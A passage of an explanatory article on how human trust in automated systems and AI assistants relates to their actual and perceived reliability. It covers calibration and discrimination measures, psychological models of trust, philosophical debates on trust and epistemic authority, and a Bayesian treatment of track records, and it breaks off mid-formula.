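# How trust in automated systems relates to beliefs about their reliability

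## Trust, reliance and reliability defined

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, study trust in automation. In this literature, an automated system is a machine that carries out a function a person used to carry out, such as an autopilot or a chatbot that answers questions. Most users cannot inspect how such a system works, so they go by their beliefs about its outputs, and they can overestimate or underestimate how reliable those outputs are. Early research dealt mainly with pilots and industrial plant operators, while much of the recent work concerns artificial intelligence that gives people advice.

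*A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes the state of research as "rather chaotic and unstructured", with several definitions in use for the same few terms.

### A shopkeeper and her assistant

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI assistant 100 questions about her taxes, and 80 of the answers are correct. The assistant's **actual reliability** on those questions is 80%. She doesn't know this figure, but she has checked a handful of answers, found them all correct, and guesses that the assistant is right about 95% of the time. That guess is its **perceived reliability**. Her **trust** is her attitude that the assistant will help her file a correct return, although she can't be sure of it and will pay the penalty if the return is wrong. **Reliance** is what she does when she copies an answer into the form without looking up the rule. Her **self-confidence**, which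 is her estimate of how well she would do unaided, also matters. Suppose she correctly estimates that she would get 60% of the answers right.

People can have a view of a machine's reliability before they use it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which participants had to spot camouflaged soldiers in about 200 photographs. The experimenters promised some participants help from a computer program and others help from a previous participant's decisions, and warned both groups that the help was not perfect. Before seeing any of this help, the first group predicted that the program would make about 14 errors (93% correct), and the second predicted that the person would make about 46 (77% correct).

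Some authors treat trust and perceived reliability as the same thing. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1998 model in which trust is the perceived probability that a system will perform reliably. This definition is simple, but it leaves out what the user has at stake.

### Why trust involves uncertainty and vulnerability

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine acting on the individual's behalf. Much later work starts from this definition.

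Uncertainty belongs in the definition because people need trust when they don't know enough to be sure. If the shopkeeper could see at a glance that an answer was right, as with a sum she can do in her head, she would not need to trust the assistant. Lee and See argue that trust guides people when a machine is too complex for them to understand fully, or when they cannot watch it all the time.

The idea that trust involves vulnerability comes from research on trust between people, above all from a 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Someone who asks an automated assistant 100 tax questions out of curiosity may estimate its reliability at 95%, but is not trusting it with anything, because they lose nothing if an answer is wrong.

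Dzindolet and colleagues report laboratory experiments in which participants could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials. Stakes of that size are probably enough to study what people believe about a machine's accuracy and how they act on those beliefs, but it is less clear whether they are enough to study trust in Lee and See's full sense.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, whereas earlier writers had defined it as a belief, an intention, a behaviour or sometimes a mixture. Eckhardt and colleagues quote a 1995 definition that covers both how far a pilot believes the automation will do its task reliably and how far the pilot behaves as if it will. If trust includes the behaviour, researchers cannot ask whether trust causes it. Lee and See therefore place trust between a person's beliefs about a machine and the intention to use it,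 and treat reliance as a separate, observable act.

Trust and reliance do not always go together. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, Eckhardt and colleagues imagine a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, after a bad experience with it. The judge might still base a sentence on the score, for lack of an alternative or to share the responsibility. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports a real case of reliance exceeding trust. In interviews and think-aloud sessions, students expressed more trust in human experts than in AI but turned to AI more, because it was always available and they did not fear looking incompetent in front of it. Since these are students' accounts of their own habits, they establish that trust and reliance can diverge, but not how often.

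### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways in which reliance goes wrong. **Misuse** is overreliance on automation, and **disuse** is neglect or underuse of it. "Misuse" here does not imply bad intentions, as it often does in ordinary English. They used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits.

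Dzindolet and colleagues use rational choice as the standard for judging whether a person relies on an aid too much or too little. By this standard, a person should rely on the aid when doing so brings the larger gain or the smaller loss. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in those cases, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would be better.

Suppose the shopkeeper must either accept all 100 of the assistant's answers, with no way to check them, or work them all out herself, and that every error is equally serious. She would make 40 errors alone and 20 with the assistant, so refusing its help would be disuse. Her accountant would make only 5 errors alone, so for the accountant, accepting the same answers would be misuse.

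The shopkeeper accepts 20 wrong answers and is still doing the best she can. Eckhardt and colleagues report that studies commonly count each case in which a user follows incorrect advice as overreliance, which would give her 20 instances. "Acceptance of wrong output" is a better name for what those studies count. Overreliance, in the sense that matters for her decision, also depends on her alternatives and on what it would cost her to check.

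Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in only 1% of fault-free checks, and one check in 1,000 has a fault. In 100,000 checks, the alarm sounds for 99 of the 100 faults and in 999 of the 99,900 checks without a fault, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are genuine. An operator who starts to ignore the alarm has correctly noticed that most of its alarms are false, but whether ignoring it is wise depends on how harmful a missed fault would be.

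Mistaken beliefs about reliability are only one source of these failures. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) distinguishes three sources. Operators may not realise that they can choose between the automated and the manual method, they may misjudge what each method is worth, or they may knowingly pick the worse one. Telling users how often a system is right would help mainly with misjudgement, so we should expect only limited benefits from it.

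### Calibration without discrimination

The shopkeeper's estimate of 95% is 15 points too high. **Calibration** is the match between a person's average confidence in a system and how often the system is right, so she would be calibrated if she lowered her estimate to 80%. She still wouldn't know which 20 answers were wrong. Telling a system's correct outputs from its incorrect ones is a separate ability called **discrimination**.

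Imagine three people who read the same 100 answers and state, for each one, how likely it is to be right:

- Ana gives 80% every time.
- Ben gives 98% to 50 answers, of which 49 are right, and 62% to the other 50, of which 31 are right.
- Cleo gives 40% to each of the 80 right answers and 10% to each of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Average confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUC) | Wrong answers found by checking the 50 least trusted |
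|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | about 10, by luck |
| Ben | 80% | 0 | 0.78 | 19 |
| Cleo | 34% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 20 |

The third column gives the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m\bigr|$$

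Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

Ana is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. She knows enough to decide whether to use the assistant at all, since 80 is more than the 60 that the shopkeeper would manage alone, but that knowledge doesn't help her decide which answers to check. Real people can be only somewhat better at telling the two apart. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants who judged chatbots' answers from the accompanying explanations had an average AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60.

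Some common performance measures make Ana's policy look good. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compared several methods of deciding whether to accept a language model's answer, including the crude rule of accepting everything. That rule was right 81% of the time and had an AUC of 0.50. But it scored 0.89 on the F1-score, a popular measure that combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. A trained confidence score with an AUC of 0.88 had an F1-score of only 0.84.

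*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows how many right answers are lost when confidence only weakly discriminates between right and wrong ones. It simulates a language model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and whose confidence is well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its right ones. At an AUC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. The paper is about a model's confidence in its own answers, but the same calculation applies to a person deciding which answers to accept.

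Cleo has the opposite problem. She sorts the answers perfectly but greatly underestimates the assistant, so she might well stop using it. Medical statisticians know this pattern from risk prediction. *A clinician’s guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a model that assigns a 7% risk to one patient and 1% to another when the observed risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly, but its risk estimates are far too low. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of heart disease risk that discriminated almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. One was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other would select 206.

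Van Calster and colleagues also distinguish stricter and looser kinds of calibration. The loosest requires only that a person's average confidence match the overall share of answers that are right. A person who gives 100% to half of the answers and 60% to the other half, when 80% of each half are right, meets this requirement despite misjudging both halves. A stricter kind, which Ana and Ben meet, requires that about 60% of all the answers given 60% are right.

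### One system, many reliabilities

The 80% figure is an average over the questions the shopkeeper happened to ask. Suppose that 50 were about ordinary deductions and the assistant got 48 right, while 50 were about sales abroad and it got 32 right. It is then 96% reliable on deductions and 64% reliable on sales abroad. Her neighbour, who only exports, can expect about 64% of its answers to be right. If the shopkeeper believes the assistant is 80% reliable, she is right overall, but her estimate is 16 points too low for deductions and 16 points too high for sales abroad. If she learned how reliability differs between the two kinds of question, she would also gain some discrimination, without having to judge individual answers on their merits.

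Lee and See distinguish two kinds of specificity in trust. When functional specificity is high, a person's trust reflects the capabilities of a system's individual functions and modes. When temporal specificity is high, it reflects changes in capability from moment to moment. They use the related term "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

Calibration also varies with the task. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on requests in Portuguese and English. One model had a calibration error of 0.045 over all the Portuguese requests and 0.312 on those about dates and times. The measure runs high in small groups, which explains some of that gap but probably not most of it. Calibration can also worsen when a model is used in a new place. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary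 artery disease that researchers built on patients from 18 European and American centres. When others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it overestimated the risk and its predictions were too extreme.

Trust can be well or badly calibrated only relative to the conditions in which a person uses the system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes this point against studies that ask for one overall rating. The question "How much do you trust AI?" has no correct answer, because AI has no single level of reliability to compare the reply with.

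### What researchers can measure

Even for a single task, comparing trust with reliability can mislead, because researchers usually measure trust on a rating scale and reliability as a percentage. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that estimated a user's trust and the AI's capability separately and acted on the difference. Every logged session began in a state of "under-trust", before the user had exchanged any messages with the AI, purely because the two measures did not match. Asking people for a percentage avoids this problem but measures perceived reliability instead of trust.

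Measures of behaviour cannot simply replace trust ratings. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers have used how often people follow a system's advice to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies and argue that neither trust ratings nor simple counts of how often people agree with a system show whether they relied on it when they should have.

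Theorists can work out how much trust or reliance would be right under stated assumptions, but this provides no measurements of either. Experimenters can fix a system's actual reliability and record both what people believe and what they do, though usually for low stakes. Surveys record self-reported trust and perceived reliability, but mostly not how often the system was right for the people surveyed. Usage logs and accident investigations document real reliance with real consequences, but researchers usually have to infer what the user believed at the time.

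## Theories of how beliefs about outputs become trust and authority

### Muir's model of trust in machines

The shopkeeper believes that her tax assistant is right about 95% of the time, but that belief alone doesn't determine whether she trusts it or stops working out the answers herself. In 1987 Bonnie Muir, a human factors researcher, proposed one of the first detailed accounts of how such beliefs lead to trust and reliance. She drew on two theories of trust between people, and developed it further in 1994.

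The sociologist Bernard Barber argued that people who trust expect the world to go on working as usual, others to do their jobs competently, and those with a duty towards them to put their interests first. The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied close relationships, argued that people first find a partner's behaviour predictable, then judge the partner to be dependable, and finally have faith, a general confidence that goes beyond what the partner has done so far. Muir argued that trust in a machine develops in similar stages.

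Lee and See report that later evidence contradicted this order. When Muir and Moray (1996) had people operate a simulated plant, faith was important early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. The operators began with a high level of trust because a written description had told them what the automation was for. Most software comes with a statement of its purpose, unlike a new partner. Lee and See conclude that trust has no fixed stages and develops from whatever information people have.

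The analogy with people has other limits. A machine has no intentions towards its user, although its designers had some when they built it. Trust between people is also mutual, because each person cares how the other sees them. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) tested whether this matters. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought they seemed untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed operator, but this made no difference to how much they delegated to the machine. In both conditions, trust fell quickly when performance declined. The analogy therefore seems to hold better for how people react to failures than for how they decide to delegate.

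### Three bases of trust and three routes to it

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on, rather than stages of trust. **Performance** is what the system does, including how reliably it does it. **Process** is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether the user is using it as they intended. For the shopkeeper, the answers she has checked are performance information. The assistant's use of the current tax code is process information, and the website's description of it as "made for small businesses" is purpose information.

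Only performance directly concerns outputs, but people use one basis to draw conclusions about another. The shopkeeper may conclude from a few right answers that the method is sound, or from the stated purpose that the answers will be right. In the second case she has a belief about the assistant's reliability before she has seen any answers. Lee and See expect trust to be robust when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. If the shopkeeper is going only by nine right answers, a wrong tenth answer may make her stop trusting the assistant. If she also knows how the assistant works and can see that it misread a table, she may just start checking answers that involve tables.

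Lee and See also describe three routes by which information turns into trust. On the **analytic** route, a person reasons from evidence, for example by estimating how often the system has been right. The **analogical** route takes less effort, because the person puts the system into a familiar category, follows a rule or goes by what others say. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because they know engineers need training and must follow regulations. Hearsay can even outweigh experience. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted this slowing.

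On the **affective** route, trust depends on feelings, and Lee and See think that this route influences the other two more than they influence it. They quote a boiler operator who used to judge the furnace by its sounds, smells and colours. He felt uncomfortable once a computer system had separated him from these, though he didn't report that it made more errors. They also cite gambling experiments in which healthy people showed bodily signs of unease about risky choices, and began to avoid them, before they could say that the choices were risky. Patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion chose much worse. These experiments show that feelings can guide decisions under uncertainty, but they didn't involve trust in machines, so they are weak evidence that feelings dominate that kind of trust.

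### From first hearing of a system to relying on it

In 2015 Hoff and Bashir published a model that sorts influences on trust in automation by source, based on a review of 127 experimental studies from 2002 to 2013. **Dispositional trust** is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which can vary with age, culture and personality. **Situational trust** depends on circumstances such as the difficulty of the task, the risks, and the person's workload and mood. **Learned trust** comes from what the person knows about the system. Part of it forms before use, and part changes during use.

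The table applies these ideas to the shopkeeper.

| Step | Her beliefs about outputs | Other influences |
|---|---|---|
| Before she hears of the assistant | None | Her general tendency to trust machines |
| A friend recommends it | "It's nearly always right" | Her opinion of the friend; the stated purpose |
| She tries it | The few answers she checks are correct | Its tone and layout; whether it feels familiar |
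| She decides whether to use it | Her estimate of 95%, against 60% for herself | The deadline, the penalty for errors, the effort of checking |
| She files the return | Nothing new | Whether she has time to do what she intended |
| She uses it again | Whatever she learned from answers she checked | Habit |

There is only poor evidence that people with a strong disposition to trust machines are careless with them. Lee and See describe a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured people's "complacency potential", a tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. This may be because people who trust readily are also better at adjusting their trust.

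A friend's recommendation probably matters a good deal to how much someone trusts an automated system. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 338 studies of trust between people. In the experimental studies, the best predictors of how trustworthy a person seemed were their reputation and their closeness to the person judging them. The paper proposes extending its theory to machines, but all the studies were about people.

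The models cover the shopkeeper's circumstances in less detail. Pak and colleagues (2017) point out in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that earlier models, including Hoff and Bashir's, only imply that trust could depend on the domain. The shopkeeper might trust similar software more for tax advice than for medical advice, even if she thought it equally reliable for both.

When the shopkeeper decides whether to rely on the assistant, she weighs her trust in it against her self-confidence, among other things. Her decision then affects what she can learn. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop in which people who don't trust a system don't use it, so they never see evidence that might change their minds. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to use a machine all the time and another to work entirely by hand. The effect is strongest for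 machines that carry out actions, such as controlling a pump, because an operator who has switched to manual control can't see how well the machine would have done. The shopkeeper can read the assistant's answers without acting on them, but she finds out whether they are right only if she checks. If trust leads her to check less, she also sees less of the evidence that could correct that trust.

Trust also takes time to adjust. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the change well. In its simplest form this is

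$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{T^{*}-T}{\tau}$$

where $T$ is current trust, $T^{*}$ is the level at which trust would settle if the system went on performing as it does now, and $\tau$ is a time constant. After a time $\tau$, trust has closed about 63% of the gap, and after $2\tau$ about 86%. Suppose that $\tau$ is ten checked answers for the shopkeeper, and that a software update makes the assistant worse. Ten checked answers later, she will still have more than a third of her adjustment to make. An equation of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance in experiments by Lee and Moray (1994).

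### Trust and mere reliance

In all these models, beliefs about outputs contribute to trust, which is a separate attitude. Many philosophers would object that what the psychologists describe is not trust. In 1986 Annette Baier distinguished trust from **mere reliance**, in which we only depend on something. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen illustrates the difference with someone who walks past his door every day at five minutes to noon, which Nguyen starts to use as his signal to go and teach. If the passerby fails to appear one day, Nguyen may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the passerby had promised to knock and forgot, Nguyen would feel betrayed. Baier thought the possibility of betrayal was what distinguished trust, and held that we can rely on objects but not trust them.

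Philosophers since Baier have disagreed about what makes betrayal possible. Baier thought we trust people when we ascribe goodwill to them. Onora O'Neill objected that we can trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Karen Jones holds that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. Katherine Hawley holds that to trust someone is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. None of these philosophers would accept that the shopkeeper trusts her assistant merely because she believes it is right 95% of the time.

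*Caveat Usor* (2023) calls philosophers "trust sceptics" if they conclude that we should speak only of reliance on AI, and "trust enthusiasts" if they say that we should develop trustworthy AI and then trust it. Sanford Goldberg suggests that people who get angry when a device fails are really holding its makers to account. This explanation works well when the maker has broken a promise. Nguyen replies that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope is thinking about what has happened to that particular rope, not about the manufacturer's intentions. He adds that the makers of machine learning systems often don't understand how those systems work.

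### Trust as ceasing to question

Nguyen argues that there is another form of trust, alongside those described by Baier and her successors, which we can have towards objects. In this sense, trusting a source on some subject means having "an attitude of not questioning" the information it provides on that subject. A person with this attitude is disposed both to accept each output immediately and to deflect questions about whether to accept it. Strong enough evidence can overcome the attitude, but it must be stronger than what would ordinarily count against believing an output.

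Two of Nguyen's examples suggest that trust is more than a belief about reliability. After another driver hit his car head-on, he lost his trust in other drivers. He says that he would have judged the average driver's goodwill and responsiveness the same before and after the crash, and he relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. Novice climbers often know that modern ropes don't break in normal use but can't put the worry out of their minds. In one training method, they fall onto the rope repeatedly until they are bored.

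A defender of the belief-only view could reply that the crash made accidents seem more likely to Nguyen, whatever he would have said if asked, or that the climbers fear heights but don't lack trust. The examples don't rule this out. Another difficulty is that a person may leave answers unchecked because checking isn't worth the time. If the shopkeeper thinks the assistant is right 95% of the time, checking takes half an hour and an error would do little harm, she doesn't need an unquestioning attitude to skip the check. The two explanations predict different behavior when circumstances change. If the penalty for errors rises tenfold, someone who is weighing the time against the harm should start checking at once, whereas someone with an unquestioning attitude will tend to carry on as before.

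Nguyen's account also helps explain how people can doubt a system in general and still accept all of its outputs. He imagines a memory researcher who knows how fallible memory is, including her own, but never questions her memory of what she had for breakfast. Someone could similarly say in a survey that chatbots often make mistakes and then accept every answer, which may be one reason stated trust correlates only weakly with use.

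Ceasing to question is useful because nobody has time to examine everything they depend on. *Caveat Usor* accepts that people can trust AI in Nguyen's sense but warns them never to do so blindly. It recommends "epistemic vigilance", a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear, without actively looking for them. This should work well for a machine that rattles before it breaks, but it will work less well for the shopkeeper's assistant if its wrong answers look just like its right ones.

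### When a judgement replaces one's own reasons

A person who stops questioning a source may still form her own opinion and compare it with the source's. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), defends a stronger kind of deference, which philosophers call **preemption**. On her view, an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces her other reasons on the question instead of adding to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes what this view would mean for AI systems and argues against it.

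The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Suppose that the shopkeeper's 100 tax questions all have yes-or-no answers, that she gets 60 right and the assistant 80, and that their errors are independent. We should then expect the following:

| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant is right** | 48 | 32 |
| **Assistant is wrong** | 12 | 8 |

If she always adopts the assistant's answer, she gets 80 right. They disagree on 44 questions, and if she keeps her own answer on a random half of these, she gets only 70 right. Any compromise like this lowers her accuracy, so she seems to do best by setting her own reasoning aside.

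Opponents of preemption hold a **total evidence** view, on which she should weigh the authority's judgement together with her own reasons. With the numbers above, this never changes which answer she should accept, because the assistant is more likely to be right in every disagreement, but it does change how confident she should be. When the two agree, the answer is right in 48 cases out of 56, or 86%, and when they disagree, the assistant is right in 32 out of 44, or 73%. If she ignores her own opinion, she should be 80% confident in every answer. If she uses it and checks the 44 disagreements, she will find 12 of the assistant's 20 errors, compared with about 9 if she checked 44 answers at random. Her own opinion therefore makes her slightly better at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones, but only if she works out her answers before she sees the assistant's.

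The total evidence view has a larger advantage when she knows something the assistant doesn't. Suppose 10 of the disagreements depend on facts about her shop that she never typed in, and she is right about 8 of them. If she overrides the assistant on those 10 alone, her score rises from 80 to 86. Defenders of preemption can answer that the assistant was never an authority on those questions. This is a fair reply, but to apply it she must use her own knowledge to decide which questions those are.

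Lange raises three objections to preemption and argues that each is stronger for AI than for people. Users may assume that a system with a good record has already considered everything they know. A system that selects what people see can keep them in a community with misguided beliefs. Finally, an opaque system gives users no reasons to replace the ones they abandon. Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that could warn people of an error. This is less true of chatbots, which often hedge, but hedging helps only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

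Lange's own rule is to defer to an AI authority except in four cases: the question falls outside the domain in which people have validated the system; there is evidence of bias or recurring errors; a comparably reliable authority disagrees; or the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. Because deference is the default, the rule is in practice closer to preemption with exceptions than the name "total evidence" suggests. It is also demanding for users, since the shopkeeper would need to know in which domains the developers had tested the assistant and what it had taken into account.

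### Whether an AI system can be an authority

In the descriptive sense, a source is an epistemic authority for someone if that person lets its judgement replace their own reasoning. AI systems can clearly be authorities in this sense, but philosophers mostly ask whether they can deserve to be. Lange adopts Christoph Jäger's definition, which requires an authority to actually be in a much better position than the other person to reach the truth, and to be able and prepared to help them reach it. The other person must also correctly recognise the authority as such.

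Lange cites Rico Hauswald, who did much to open this debate, for a functional view, on which authority depends on being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. On the rival view, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements, which would probably rule out current AI systems. Lange argues that we should drop the belief requirement because AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, calls this general approach the "Revisionary Stance", because its supporters revise old concepts to suit AI or invent new ones. But if we redefine authority to fit AI systems, we learn nothing new by calling them authorities.

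Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that large language models cannot take responsibility or be accountable, and so cannot be authorities. "Bullshit" here is a philosopher's term for speech produced without concern for the truth. Hauswald, in the title of a reply in the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective*, asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". This is a good question, since a thermometer is usually right without any concern for the truth. Pointing to accuracy does less to answer Mizrahi's point about accountability. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, similarly argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

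In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate they are, and so reject any duty to rely on them for their accuracy alone. According to a summary from Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they do allow AI systems a weak form of authority in certain contexts.

These disagreements matter less to the shopkeeper than they may seem. If she only wants correct answers, only the assistant's accuracy and her own matter. If she wants someone to take responsibility for a mistake, she needs her accountant or the company that sells the assistant, even if the assistant is more accurate than either.

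### Computational reliabilism

If accuracy is what matters, the shopkeeper needs some reason to believe the assistant is accurate, even though she can't follow how it reaches its answers. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek addressed this problem in 2018 for computer simulations, which can involve far more steps than any person could check. Their answer, **computational reliabilism**, adapts an older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On their view, scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results without understanding every step, provided the simulation is reliable.

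Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for a simulation's reliability. Scientists can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can also check whether different models give the same result, look at how similar simulations have succeeded or failed, and draw on expert knowledge in building and judging the simulation. Because only some of this evidence is a record of past outputs, computational reliabilism requires more than a good score on those outputs.

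*Believing on Trust* (2014) applies the same older theory to trust itself to explain how trusting a source can produce knowledge. On this approach, trust could be more than a belief about reliability and still be justified by reliability. For example, trust as Nguyen describes it, an unquestioning attitude, would lead to knowledge when, and only when, the source is reliable.

All such theories have a well-known difficulty in saying which process has to be reliable. The shopkeeper's assistant answers her questions about sales abroad much less reliably than her questions as a whole, so whether her belief about an export rule comes from a reliable process depends on which category of questions we use. The narrowest relevant category seems best, but it contains few past cases to judge by. A software update or a change in the law could also make the whole record out of date.

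Another objection is that a process can be reliable without the user having any reason to think so. If the shopkeeper picked her assistant at random and it happened to be excellent, many philosophers would say that she isn't justified in believing its answers. Durán and Formanek's four sources partly answer this objection for scientists, who can examine the evidence themselves. Most chatbot users can't, so they have to trust whoever did the testing.

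Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this dependence on others is a problem even within science. Scientists constantly use results that they can't check, and on the widely accepted view this requires trust between accountable people, not just reliance. Koskinen argues that when a team uses an essentially opaque AI system, nobody can fully answer for the result. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that epistemic trust in AI-based science doesn't require full transparency. Peters has a point, since scientists can take responsibility for how they tested a system without being able to explain each of its outputs. The assurance this provides depends on the quality of the tests and extends only to the kinds of task they covered.

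## Theories of when trust exceeds the evidence

### Two ways to trust too much

Track records, tests and recommendations each support some degree of trust in a system. People can trust it more than this evidence supports, or more than its actual reliability warrants. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

Trust is **unwarranted** if it is higher than the evidence available to the person supports. Suppose the shopkeeper had chosen her tax assistant for its attractive logo and felt sure, before checking any answers, that it was right 95% of the time. Her trust would be unwarranted even if the assistant really was right 95% of the time. Now suppose that her accountant has checked 300 answers from a different assistant, found them all correct, and believes that it is right 99% of the time. If an overnight update makes it right only 80% of the time, the accountant's trust the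 next morning is higher than the assistant's actual reliability, but it isn't unwarranted, because the available evidence still supports it.

Both standards are useful. Nobody can adjust their trust to facts they have no way of learning, so calling the accountant careless would be unfair. But until the accountant finds out about the update, the wrong answers will do as much damage as if the accountant had been careless.

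*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines warranted trust by its cause. A person's trust in an AI model counts as warranted if changing the model's ability to do its job would change the trust. The paper gives the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. A polished interface may correlate with accuracy, because well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it as much as before. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is accurate and the user is never disappointed.

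The causal definition works for the shopkeeper's logo, but it ignores how much trust a person has. Suppose she checked ten answers, found them all correct and became certain that the assistant never errs. Her trust would meet the definition, because a worse assistant would probably have produced a worse record, but it would far exceed what ten answers can support. Terminology also varies. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes warranted from appropriate trust, and allows that trust can be appropriate without clear evidence.

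### What a track record supports

The Beta-binomial model, a standard tool of Bayesian statistics, can tell us how much trust ten correct answers do support. Let $p$ be the share of questions of a certain kind that the assistant answers correctly. Before she checks anything, the shopkeeper treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If she then checks $n$ answers and finds $k$ of them correct, Bayes' rule makes the probability density of each value of $p$ proportional to

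$$p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

This is a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. Its mean, which is the probability she should give to the next answer being right, is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If all $n$ answers were correct, the probability that $p$ exceeds some value $x$ is

$$P(p>x)=1-x^{\,n+1}$$

After ten correct answers out of ten, the mean is 11/12, or about 92%. Setting $x^{11}=0.05$ gives $x\approx 0.76$, so she can be 95% sure that the assistant's accuracy is above about 76%.

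| Answers checked, all correct | Probability that the next is right | Accuracy she can be 95% sure it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 86% | 61% |
| 10 | 92% | 76% |
| 30 | 97% | 91% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% |
| 298 | 99.7% | 99% |

The shopkeeper's guess of 95% is therefore only a little too high after ten correct answers, but she shouldn't be very confident in it. Under the model, the probability that the assistant's accuracy exceeds 95% is just 43%. Her assistant is in fact right 80% of the time, and roughly one in nine users of such an assistant would see it answer ten out of ten random questions correctly.

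High reliability takes a lot of evidence to establish. To be 95% sure that a chatbot is right more than 99% of the time, a user would need to check 298 answers and find them all correct. If one answer were wrong, the user would need to check 472 in total. Few users will ever do this, so someone who is confident that a chatbot is 99% accurate either has other evidence or is more confident than the evidence supports.

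Other evidence can enter the model through the prior. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a person's perceived reliability as a weighted average of what someone has told them and what they have seen:

$$\frac{w\,r+m}{w+n}$$

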